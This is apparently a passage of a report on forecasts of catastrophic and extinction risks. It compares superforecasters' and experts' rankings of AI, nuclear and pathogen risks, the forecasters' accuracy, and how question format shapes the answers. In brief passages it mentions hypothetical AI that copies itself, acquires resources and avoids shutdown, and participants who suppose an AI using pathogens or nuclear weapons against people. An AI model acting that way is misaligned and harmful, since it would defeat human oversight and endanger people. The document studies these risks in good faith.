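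The superforecasters' median estimates for the separate causes of extinction add up to about 0.47%, less than half of their 1% median for extinction from any cause. The organisers asked about the total separately, and superforecasters may have included dangers that were not on the list. The gap could also arise without any unlisted dangers, because the medians for separate causes don't have to add up to the median total. If three people each see a 3% risk of extinction and each attributes it entirely to a different cause, the median for every cause is zero and the median total is 3%.

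### When nuclear weapons and AI change places

The reversal between catastrophe and extinction described earlier occurs only among the superforecasters. The domain experts put AI first for both outcomes.

Other risks also change rank between catastrophe and extinction. The superforecasters ranked the risks of catastrophe in the order nuclear weapons, AI, natural pathogens, engineered pathogens and non-human causes. They ranked the risks of extinction in the order AI, nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens, non-human causes and natural pathogens. The Spearman correlation between these two orders is 0.6, so even among the same people, a ranking of catastrophes is a rather poor substitute for a ranking of extinction risks.

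The ranking changes because superforecasters expected some kinds of catastrophe to be deadlier than others. Dividing their median extinction forecast by their median catastrophe forecast gives about 18% for AI, 1.9% for nuclear weapons and 0.2% for natural pathogens. These figures are rough, because a ratio of medians can differ from the median of individual forecasters' ratios. If the figure for AI were below 3.5%, nuclear weapons would rank first for extinction as well.

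AI's first place in the extinction ranking therefore depends on the belief that an AI able to kill a tenth of humanity would have a fair chance of killing almost everyone else. This belief rests more on argument than on any record of past events, and the teams disagreed about it. Some members argued that millions of people live in very remote places and that an AI would have little reason to make the great effort needed to reach them. Others suggested that it could use engineered diseases, nuclear weapons, tiny robots or technologies not yet invented, and that it might need to succeed only once.

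The experts' estimate of the risk from nuclear weapons was twice the superforecasters' for catastrophe but more than seven times theirs for extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that the groups disagreed less about the chance of nuclear war than about *nuclear winter*, the theory that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests. Some forecasters believed that even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic nuclear winter, while others doubted that a global nuclear war would cause one at all.

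The order of spending could also change with the question. AI got the largest share of an extra $10,000. But when participants divided $50 billion in an imaginary world where nobody was yet spending anything to avoid catastrophes, the superforecasters gave the most to nuclear weapons and the second most to AI in the final survey.

### How the order depends on the date

AI and nuclear weapons also change places as the deadline moves. These are the medians for three dates:

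| Outcome and group | Risk | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, superforecasters | AI | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | Nuclear | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
| Extinction, domain experts | AI | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| | Nuclear | 0.02% | 0.12% | 0.55% |
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | AI | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | Nuclear | 0.5% | 1.83% | 4% |
| Catastrophe, domain experts | AI | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
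| | Nuclear | 1% | 3.4% | 8% |

Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were ten times as likely as AI to cause human extinction by 2030. They also ranked AI below non-human causes such as asteroids, which they put at 0.0004%. For extinction by 2050, they ranked AI first, at three times the probability for nuclear weapons. They never ranked AI first for catastrophe, but they thought nuclear weapons were 50 times as likely as AI to cause one by 2030 and less than twice as likely by 2100. Domain experts gave AI and nuclear weapons the same probability of causing extinction by 2030. For catastrophe, they ranked nuclear weapons above AI by 2030 and AI above nuclear weapons by 2050.

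This kind of reversal has an obvious reason, so it doesn't make a ranking unreliable. Nuclear weapons already exist, and thousands could be launched tomorrow. Most participants expected that an AI able to kill everyone would take decades to build, if anyone could build it at all.

A survey after the tournament shows that the expected timing of *artificial general intelligence* affected forecasts of extinction from AI. The institute defined the term as AI that can cheaply replace all human labour, or that transforms the world as much as such AI would, and asked participants to assume that it arrives by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters raised their median for extinction from AI by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. Under the same assumption, the two groups' medians for extinction by 2200 were 3% and 7%, respectively.

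Someone who gave both of the superforecasters' answers could not consistently put the chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070 above 22.5%, because a higher chance would by itself bring the risk above 0.225%. Forecasts closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Anyone who has since come to expect such AI sooner, but still accepts the superforecasters' other judgments, should rank AI higher for the earlier dates.

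### Disagreement within the groups

The individual forecasts, which the institute published, varied enormously around the medians. Among the 88 superforecasters who estimated the chance of extinction from AI by 2100, the highest estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest one above zero. Some answered exactly zero, either because they thought extinction impossible or because they rounded down.

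The AI experts were less divided about 2100. Most of their 29 answers lay between one in a thousand and near certainty, with two far below that. But their answers for 2030 ranged over about ten orders of magnitude. The 15 participants whom the institute classed as general experts on existential risk agreed most about 2100, but their answers still differed by a factor of 10 to 100.

Superforecasters disagreed more about AI than about nuclear weapons or non-human causes. The nuclear experts disagreed slightly more about nuclear weapons than about AI, but there were only 13 or 14 of them. AI estimates are therefore usually the noisiest, so the correction for random error discussed earlier would usually affect them most.

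Forecasters agreed on little even about nuclear weapons, which have almost 80 years of history. Some counted Hiroshima and Nagasaki as one or two hostile uses in 77 years. Others excluded them because they happened during a world war, or because neither killed anything close to a tenth of humanity, and so started from zero. Some of these forecasters used the "rule of three", by which something that hasn't happened in *n* years is very unlikely to have a yearly probability above 3/*n*. With *n* = 77, this gives an upper limit, not a best guess, of 3.9% a year. One team noted that different starting points changed the answer by "an order of magnitude, or even more".

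Such disagreements matter less to a ranking if the same people give higher estimates for every risk, and participants who gave higher estimates for AI did tend to give higher estimates for pathogens and nuclear weapons too. But we can't tell from the medians how many individuals put AI above nuclear weapons. Suppose one forecaster gives 0.01% for AI and 0.02% for nuclear weapons, a second gives 0.4% and 0.6%, and a third gives 0.5% and 0.07%. The medians are 0.4% for AI and 0.07% for nuclear weapons, close to the superforecasters' actual medians, yet two of the three forecasters consider nuclear weapons more dangerous.

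### Whether specialists put their own subject first

Domain experts gave higher estimates than superforecasters for AI, nuclear weapons and pathogens. The experts were more pessimistic in general, so comparing specialists with experts in other fields is a better way to test whether specialists exaggerate the danger they study.

The institute published that comparison for nuclear weapons. Nuclear experts and experts in other fields both gave a median of 8% for catastrophe by 2100. For catastrophe by 2030, the nuclear experts gave a lower figure, 1% against 1.4%. They gave a clearly higher figure only for extinction, 0.55% against 0.19%, and the general experts on existential risk were higher still, at 0.7%. So nuclear experts do not generally rate their own subject as more dangerous than outsiders do, though 13 people are too few to settle the matter.

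The experts in other fields may not have formed their own views either. One biology expert reported going along with everyone else's predictions on the AI questions. The same expert gave biological catastrophes a higher probability than the superforecasters did but couldn't persuade them, partly because the rules barred sharing hazardous information.

Williams notes that experts gave higher probabilities than superforecasters that pathogens, especially engineered ones, would kill a large share of humanity. But the two groups gave fairly similar answers when the institute asked about particular routes to that outcome, such as laboratory escapes and biological weapons. She suggests that at least one group wasn't connecting its overall estimate to its estimates for the separate routes, or that experts had other routes in mind, such as an AI releasing a pathogen.

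### Why so few people changed their minds

The two groups barely moved closer together over four months of discussion. Honest people who share their evidence and respect each other's judgment should usually end up closer to agreement, and the prizes gave participants a reason to explain their views well.

In their 2025 article on the tournament, Karger and colleagues suggest that participants looked mainly for evidence that supported what they already believed. On long-run questions they could do this without much fear of embarrassment, since nobody would soon prove them wrong. The researchers note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and that they overestimated how worried other people were. The first observation is weak evidence, however, because someone who sincerely expects dangerous AI to arrive in the 2050s would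 also make extreme forecasts only for the long run.

Several participants blamed the format. They had to discuss dozens of questions in written comments, often waited more than a week for a reply, and hardly knew their teammates. One spent 90 minutes on a single initial forecast about pandemics. Another, a superforecaster, thought the debate should have focused on a few central disagreements, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. That participant could not get sceptical superforecasters to look closely at recent progress in AI. A participant on the other side complained that most people who worried about AI had only a surface understanding of machine learning.

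In *#200*, an 80,000 Hours interview (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Ezra Karger responded to the criticism that engagement in the tournament was poor. He described a smaller follow-up debate about AI in which people spent 50 to 100 hours on the subject and came to understand each other's arguments, but hardly converged. He saw no evidence that 1,000 hours would have been enough. The follow-up shows that better engagement doesn't guarantee agreement, but it doesn't show that engagement in the original tournament was good.

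Karger finds it more plausible that the two sides differ in their long-run expectations, which no event in the next few years can test, and in how fragile they think the world is. Different views of fragility would explain why the same people gave high estimates for AI, pathogens and nuclear weapons, and would cast less doubt on the ranking of the risks than on the probabilities assigned to them.

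Public commitment may also have made people stubborn, since it is easier to back down when nobody knows which position you held before. One participant wondered whether strong team identities had encouraged a tribal attitude. *Deep Analysis*, an unverified AI-written comparison of drafts of the tournament paper, quotes an acknowledgment in the published version that not keeping participants anonymous throughout may have been a mistake.

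### Objections to the sample and the questions

The experts were not typical of their professions. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The institute accepts that its biorisk experts were probably more worried about extreme disasters than attendees of an ordinary health security conference. If effective altruists are especially worried about AI, their presence could put AI too high in the experts' ranking, but it cannot easily explain why the superforecasters also ranked AI first for extinction.

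Experts also dropped out more often than superforecasters (51% versus 19%). One commenter suggested that the experts who joined such an unusual, months-long project and stayed may be open to strange ideas, including the idea that AI could end the world. The number of biorisk experts who answered the survey fell from 14 before the tournament to seven after it. Williams replied that the changes she reports between the two surveys remain when she counts only the people who answered both.

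Some participants doubted the quality of the superforecasters. One said that the organisers had counted him as a superforecaster although he wasn't one, and that only about a third of his group joined the discussion. Another recalled someone who gave an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible. Such answers would hardly affect a median unless many people were careless.

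Reviewers for The Unjournal, which organises public reviews of research, wanted more statistical analysis in the tournament paper. The institute did publish confidence intervals, which one reader found surprisingly narrow. For total extinction risk, the upper end was only two to five times the lower end. A commenter explained that the intervals describe uncertainty about each group's median forecast. They don't include each forecaster's own uncertainty or show that the true risk lies inside them.

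Karger concedes that researchers don't yet know how to get good forecasts of very unlikely events. The tournament asked for percentages, and members of the public gave far lower estimates of extinction risk when they answered in the form "1 in X". The institute has not shown how much this change of format would affect superforecasters or experts. One of its employees expected a smaller effect, because superforecasters are used to thinking about probabilities and most of the experts had already formed a view.

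The question materials may have influenced the answers too. Participants saw a list of seven earlier estimates of the risk from AI, including Ord's 10% and four of 5%. One participant, who put extinction from AI at 22%, suspected that others treated Ord's figure as the highest respectable answer. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% shows that many people ignored the list. But because participants saw Ord's estimate before making their own, their forecasts are not a fully independent check on his ranking.

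## Scored forecasts and structured debate as tests of whom to believe

Superforecasters and domain experts ended the 2022 tournament almost as far apart as they began. Researchers have since tried to find out whom to believe by scoring both groups on questions that already have answers, and by asking people who disagree about AI to look for future events that would change their minds.

### The first 38 answers

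By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. These covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and bioweapons. Superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, released in September 2025. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that chance could easily produce. A sample of the educated public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them third from the bottom in a class of 100.

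The Forecasting Research Institute reports that individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that the median beat the "no change" rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

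Losing to the "no change" rule is weak evidence about how well someone forecasts extinction. The rule never predicts extinction, so it will be right on that question unless extinction happens, and then nobody will be left to score it.

Participants badly underestimated progress in AI. These are the chances they gave to results that AI systems went on to achieve:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
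|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The same general advances in AI led to all four results. Treated as a single surprise, the results favour the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters' by only about 2.5 to 1. If they were independent, they would favour it by about 65 to 1.

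By contrast, participants overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year. Superforecasters had expected 320,000 tonnes and experts 600,000.

In both fields, the experts expected more technological change than the superforecasters did, which made the experts more accurate about AI and less accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture. Someone relying on past accuracy would therefore trust different groups in different fields, but a ranking of catastrophes covers several fields at once. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, notes that superforecasters' skill in one domain does not necessarily carry over to others.

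### AI forecasts since then

Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI on some measures. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts to predict the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The set had only 15 problems, though, so a score of 33% meant solving five.

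In April and May 2026 the panel predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The median expert said 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

People who already expected rapid progress did better on benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses forecasts by 421 people, three-quarters of whom saw more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Their forecasts were too low for a cybersecurity benchmark and too high for a programming one. They expected the combined annualised revenue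 of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, about half the true figure. Those who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later.

Superforecasters have changed their minds about AI more than experts have. In 2022, superforecasters expected advanced AI in 2060 and experts expected it in 2046. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which used a different panel and definition, reports median dates for artificial general intelligence of 2047 for superforecasters and 2050 for experts. It also compares answers the same people gave nine months apart. Superforecasters' estimates of AI's impact by 2040 rose by 0.39 levels on a ten-level scale, and experts' estimates rose by 0.20.

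### What the errors could do to a ranking

The errors about AI and climate technology ran in opposite directions, but both could make people underestimate danger. People have less reason to fear AI if they expect it to stay weak, and less reason to fear warming if they expect cheap hydrogen and large-scale carbon capture. Correcting both errors might therefore move AI and climate change up relative to nuclear war and pandemics without changing which of the two ranks higher.

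The superforecasters' ranking of catastrophes is the most vulnerable to this correction. They put the nuclear risk by 2100 at about 1.9 times the risk from AI. If they were right about nuclear weapons but understated the AI risk by more than a factor of 1.9, AI should rank first. The correction would not change their ranking for extinction, where AI was already ahead, or either of the experts' rankings for 2100.

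But nobody knows how to convert a missed benchmark into a correction factor for deaths. Let *A* be the arrival of very capable AI this century and *E* extinction caused by AI. If only very capable AI could kill everyone, then

P(*E*) = P(*A*) × P(*E* | *A*).

Fast progress on benchmarks is mainly evidence about P(*A*). It is much weaker evidence about P(*E* | *A*), which depends on what goals such systems would have, how hard it is to kill every human and how well governments would respond. Superforecasters put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 1% even when they assumed that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070. Someone who accepts that estimate and becomes certain that it will arrive by then should therefore also put the risk at 1%, well below the AI experts' 3%. Very fast progress might also raise P(*E* | *A*) by leaving less time to prepare, but benchmark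 scores do not measure that effect.

Karger looked for short-run questions on which the most and least worried participants disagreed, but says in his 80,000 Hours interview that he found few. He compares the problem to telling a flat line from an exponential curve near its start. A year before the scores came out, he predicted they would give a muddled picture of who was right about risk. They did, since participants' accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of any long-term risk.

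More questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A "yes" would count in the experts' favour on AI progress, but it would not settle P(*E* | *A*).

Using AI systems as forecasters does not avoid this difficulty. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several AI systems now appear to beat superforecasters on some kinds of questions. Those questions have known answers, so the systems' forecasts about extinction are as untested as anyone else's.

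### A debate built to find the disagreement

If scores cannot settle who is right, a well-designed debate might still show what the two sides disagree about. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) describes an *adversarial collaboration*, a project in which opponents work together on a question that divides them. Karger mentioned this follow-up debate in answer to the tournament's critics. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it over eight weeks in April and May 2023, with 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The organisers found the worried participants, all domain experts, through the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and through the effective altruism movement. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters.

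The worried group's median estimate for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% at the start to 20% at the end, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. Many participants said their changes had nothing to do with the debate. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31.

Opponents in other fields also rarely convert each other. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveys scholars who had taken part in these collaborations. About 34% said that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said nobody's had, and 41% said it was complicated.

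Newcomers to the subject are easier to persuade. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people before and after a Harvard event about a book that predicts human extinction from AI. Of those who had known little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates of the risk and none lowered them. Of the self-described experts, none raised their estimates and 20% lowered them. Soares co-wrote the book, and people who attend such an event are not typical, but the contrast suggests that whether a debate changes minds depends heavily on what people have already heard.

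The organisers of the 2023 project asked participants to find *cruxes*, questions with answers by 2030 that would change their estimates as much as possible. Suppose someone's estimate of catastrophe is *p*, and they give an event a probability *q*. Their estimate would become *p*₁ if the event happened and *p*₀ if it didn't. To be consistent, they need

*p* = *qp*₁ + (1 − *q*)*p*₀.

A simple measure of how much they should expect to learn is the average size of the change,

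*q*|*p*₁ − *p*| + (1 − *q*)|*p*₀ − *p*|.

One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would have raised the sceptics' estimate from 0.1% to about 1%. But they thought the finding had only about a 1% chance of happening, so by this measure they expected their estimate to move by 0.018 percentage points. The worried group would have become less worried if years passed without such a finding.

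For a typical pair of opponents, 22.7 percentage points apart, learning the answer to one of the best questions should close the gap by about 1.2 points, or 5%. The institute notes that a question able to do much more would probably already have reduced the disagreement. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities, which people often argue about, were not strong cruxes. The worried group mostly wanted to know about progress in giving AI the right goals, while the sceptics wanted evidence of lethal technologies or of an AI actually seeking power.

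The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group an 88% chance, that AI would surpass humans in more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100. If only such AI could cause a catastrophe, dividing each group's risk estimate by its probability that such AI arrives gives the risk after arrival, which is about 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the worried group. These figures are rough because they are ratios of medians, but nearly all the disagreement is about what happens after powerful AI arrives.

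### Agreement over a thousand years

The groups' forecasts were much closer when the organisers asked about the next thousand years. The worried group gave a median probability of 40%, and the sceptics 30%, for a set of bad outcomes from AI that was broader than existential catastrophe. It included human extinction and also major falls in population or human well-being that people might survive. The longer period and the broader definition could each explain part of the convergence.

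Timing mattered, however. The worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Many sceptics considered their own estimates of the risk worryingly high.

This agreement doesn't tell us where AI ranks, because a thousand years raises other risks too. The tournament's superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of killing a tenth of humanity over about 78 years. If that risk stayed constant, the chance over a thousand years would be

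1 − 0.96^(1000/78) ≈ 41%,

which is close to the worried group's 40% for AI and well above the sceptics' 30%. For extinction, the same calculation turns 0.074% into only 0.9%. Nobody can expect nuclear risk to stay constant for a thousand years, but the example shows that AI's lead over such a period would again depend on how severe an outcome has to be.

The two groups also reasoned differently. The sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived, and put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. One reader of the institute's summary asked whether they reason this way about most subjects or only about AI. The answer matters for rankings because a judge who relies on theory for AI and on the historical record for nuclear war may rank AI higher because the method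 changed. The 2023 project covered only AI, so it can't show how often this happens.

### Whether governments should use the numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor consider three ways a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic.

Forecasters can't estimate AI risk by counting similar events, as a car insurer does, because AI has no close precedent. They can't tell from extinct animals or the Industrial Revolution how likely people are to lose control of a superintelligent machine. They also lack a reliable theory for calculating the risk, like the one for asteroids, where astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. Forecasters therefore rely on personal judgment, which varies widely. A quarter of the tournament's AI experts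 put the chance of extinction from AI at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at or very near zero.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that a track record can't show who exaggerates tiny risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this floor, ε, affects only a small share of forecasts. The accurate forecaster's average advantage is then of order ε² under the logarithmic score and ε³ under the Brier score, two common scoring rules. Random error in an average of *N* scores shrinks only as 1/√*N*, so telling the two forecasters apart takes roughly 1/ε⁴ forecasts with the logarithmic score (a hundred million for a 1% floor) and 1/ε⁶ with the Brier score (a trillion).

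These numbers assume that the two people forecast different events. In a tournament they answer the same questions, so luck on ordinary events affects both equally and cancels out. The accurate forecaster would then need about 100,000 questions to have a 95% chance of scoring better. About 1,000 would be enough if every event had a true probability below 1%, and about five of those events would happen when the other forecaster had expected ten. Exaggeration of rare events is therefore easier to detect than the essay suggests, though 38 questions are still far too few. Karger hopes to study the problem using rare events whose rates researchers know, such as deaths from bee stings, but he concedes that skill at forecasting those may not carry over to AI.

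Narayanan and Kapoor also think estimates of AI risk are probably too high, partly because people who worry about AI are more likely to take up forecasting it. Karger has some evidence for this. Three superforecasters told him they wouldn't join the tournament because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks. But he adds that the most worried experts may also have stayed away, because they were too busy working on the dangers.

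The essay's case is partly about legitimacy. Governments have to justify burdensome restrictions to the people subject to them, and they cannot do that with a number nobody can explain. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favour policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and oppose restricting AI development, which they think would increase the risk. One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would increase it, and that good policies should also help if the risk is high.

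Karger defends forecasting on the grounds that officials rely on forecasts whether or not anyone writes them down. When Congress holds a hearing on the dangers of AI, for example, it has already assumed that the risk is large enough to discuss. Publishing the numbers lets people say where they disagree. Molly Hickman, who worked at Metaculus and was one of the researchers behind the 2023 debate, replies to Narayanan and Kapoor in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), arguing that probabilities make forecasters accountable and can complement tools such as scenario planning. Accountability is a good argument for forecasts of the next few years but a weak one for forecasts of extinction, because no one will ever score them.

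Karger suggests that officials try both groups' numbers and see whether the decision changes, rather than pick one group to trust. In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, a study of whether scientific progress is worth its dangers, Matt Clancy treats the tournament as the "gold standard" for future biological catastrophes. His results depend heavily on whether he uses the superforecasters' figures or the experts'. Karger thinks a result that changes this way should make people less confident in the conclusion. He also accepts that there is little evidence so far that such subjective forecasts improve policy, and that officials reasonably want explanations as well as numbers.

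### Whether comparisons survive the objection

Ranking two risks can take less information than estimating the probability of each. Suppose someone could establish only that the risk of extinction from AI this century is between 0.01% and 10%. That range is too wide for most cost-benefit calculations, but all of it lies above Ord's figure of one in a million for asteroids. The lower limit is hard to justify, though. Narayanan and Kapoor say no one can tell whether the risk from AI is 1% or one in a million, and if they are right, even ranking AI above asteroids is a guess.

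Part of Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies to rankings as well as to probabilities. A judge's general pessimism may cancel out in a comparison of two dangers, but the biases they describe are specific to AI and so would raise its rank.

People can rank some risks without a forecast. Almost everyone would call AI a greater danger than alien invasion, although that judgment has no better statistical basis than a forecast about AI. They can point to reasons that others can examine, such as the absence of any sign of aliens and the large sums companies spend on making AI more capable. Such reasons can support a rough ranking without supporting a claim that one risk is 5 or 100 times as large as another.

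Karger's check also works for rankings. The tournament's two groups both ranked AI above nuclear weapons as a cause of extinction by 2100, so a funder concerned only with extinction would choose the same priority whichever group it believed. For a funder concerned with the death of a tenth of humanity, the choice would depend on the group, because the superforecasters ranked nuclear weapons first. The first funder could still be wrong, since both groups may share a mistake and, as Karger points out, the truth may lie outside the range between their forecasts.

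## The same question in percentages, in odds and in other words

Superforecasters and experts both answered the tournament's questions in percentages. If percentages distort people's estimates of very unlikely events, the distortion would affect both groups, and comparing the groups would not reveal it. The Forecasting Research Institute found signs of a very large distortion when it asked the public some of the same questions.

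### One sample, two formats

The institute surveyed 912 college graduates. Their median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both estimates fall between the superforecasters' and the experts' figures.

In a follow-up survey, the institute asked people from the same sample again, in a different way. It first showed them ten events with their probabilities. These included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). Respondents then filled in the X in a "1-in-X" chance of each disaster. The estimates collapsed:

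| Median estimate | As a percentage | As "1 in X", after the examples | Fell by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause by 2100 | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |
| AI estimate ÷ total estimate | 0.4 | 0.5 | – |

The percentages may be far too high, but the odds are not necessarily more accurate, since they look far too low. Ord's estimate for asteroids and comets alone is 1 in a million per century, more than ten times the respondents' figure for all causes of extinction combined.

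The ratio between the two estimates rose by only a quarter, while each estimate fell by a factor of more than half a million. The effect of the format seems to have cancelled out in the comparison, much as a judge's general pessimism would. This is some evidence that comparisons depend less on the format than absolute estimates do.

But this evidence is weaker than it looks, partly because these are ratios of medians, which can hide what individuals think, as they can in the tournament. Individuals' ratios could change a great deal between formats while the ratio of medians stayed the same.

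Second, the total includes AI, so nobody who answers consistently can give AI a ratio above 1. The ratio could have fallen to a thousandth, and the fact that it didn't is some evidence that respondents have real opinions about AI. But they may have answered one question and then adjusted that number slightly for the next. Lichtenstein and colleagues suspected that people anchor on their own earlier answers, which would keep the ratio steady even among people with no real opinion about AI.

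Third, AI's share of the total doesn't always determine which risks it outranks. If the causes don't overlap, someone who attributes more than half of the total to AI must rank it first, but someone who attributes 40% to AI could still rank nuclear war higher, at up to 60%. A proper test would be to ask the same people about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and asteroids in both formats, and count how many reversed the order of any two.

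The result shows much more clearly why estimates in different formats shouldn't be compared. Combining the graduates' 2% for AI with their 1 in 15 million for all causes would make AI 300,000 times as likely to cause extinction as all causes combined, including AI. The format also determines whether the public looks more or less worried than forecasters. In percentages, the graduates' estimate for AI was about five times the superforecasters' 0.38%. In odds, it was less than 1/100,000 of the superforecasters' figure. Published lists often set a percentage for AI beside a "1 in X" figure for asteroids, so part of the gap between them could come from the format.

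### The odds or the examples

The follow-up survey changed two things at once: the way people wrote their answers and the examples they saw first. Of the four possible combinations, the institute asked only two:

| | Without the rare examples | With the rare examples |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 5% for any cause, 2% for AI | Not asked |
| "1 in X" | Not asked | 1 in 15 million for any cause, 1 in 30 million for AI |

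Either change could have lowered the estimates. People mostly see percentages between 1 and 99, in election forecasts for instance, and see long odds in lotteries. Someone who thinks extinction is "extremely unlikely but possible" might therefore write 1% when asked for a percentage and 1 in a million when asked for odds, and mean the same thing by both.

*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), which gives advice on presenting numbers to the public, reports that a "1 in 20" risk generally seems larger than a 5% risk. People would therefore give a lower probability in odds than in percentages to express the same degree of worry. This is consistent with estimates falling when people answer in odds, but it can hardly account for the size of the drop, since a 1 in 20 chance of dying doesn't feel hundreds of thousands of times worse than a 5% chance.

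The examples themselves could have strongly affected the answers. They ran down to 1 in 10 million, and both median answers were just below that. Respondents may have thought that human extinction must be less likely than anything on the list, without having a particular number in mind. The examples may also have helped by reminding people how small a probability can be.

One reader of the tournament report proposed testing the missing combinations of answer format and examples. Some people would answer in percentages after seeing that lightning kills 0.0003% of people, and others would answer in odds after seeing only common events, such as a die landing on 5 (1 in 6). If estimates fell in the first group and stayed high in the second, the examples would be responsible for the lower estimates. *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, a later experiment on formats,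 does not settle this, because it compared probabilities with quantiles (answers such as "there is a 90% chance that the price will stay below $80") in five surveys of 1,147 people.

The effect on specialists matters more for published rankings. An institute employee expected the format to affect forecasters and experts less than the public, but even a much smaller effect would matter, especially if it varied between groups. The AI experts' median for extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the nuclear experts' was 0.55%. If switching to odds lowered the AI estimate a thousandfold and the nuclear estimate a hundredfold, they would become 0.003% and 0.0055%, and nuclear weapons would rank first. The superforecasters' ranking is less vulnerable to this problem because mostly the same people judged both risks, although the format could still affect their estimates for different risks unevenly.

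Percentages can also hide a ranking that people have in mind. Suppose someone believes that AI has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction and asteroids a 1 in a million chance. If they think in whole percentages, both answers will be 0% or 1%, and the thousandfold difference disappears. Another reader of the tournament report suggested asking people to choose an order of magnitude first, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then give a number. Researchers could also show respondents the ratio between two risks that their answers imply and let them revise. The comparison would then at least be something respondents had considered, instead of a by-product of two separate answers.

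### How the wording changes AI researchers' answers

AI Impacts, a research group, has repeatedly surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. In October 2023, 2,778 researchers responded, and different groups of them received different versions of a question about extinction. The basic version asks how likely progress in AI is to one day lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reuses this version.

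| Version | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause this outcome | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems causes this outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause this outcome within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The second version describes a narrower event than the first. AI advances could destroy or disempower humanity through loss of control, but also through deliberate misuse. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* asks 241 AI models to choose the most likely cause of such a disaster from four categories, only one of which is loss of control. The narrower event therefore can't be more probable than the broader one, yet its median estimate was twice as high.

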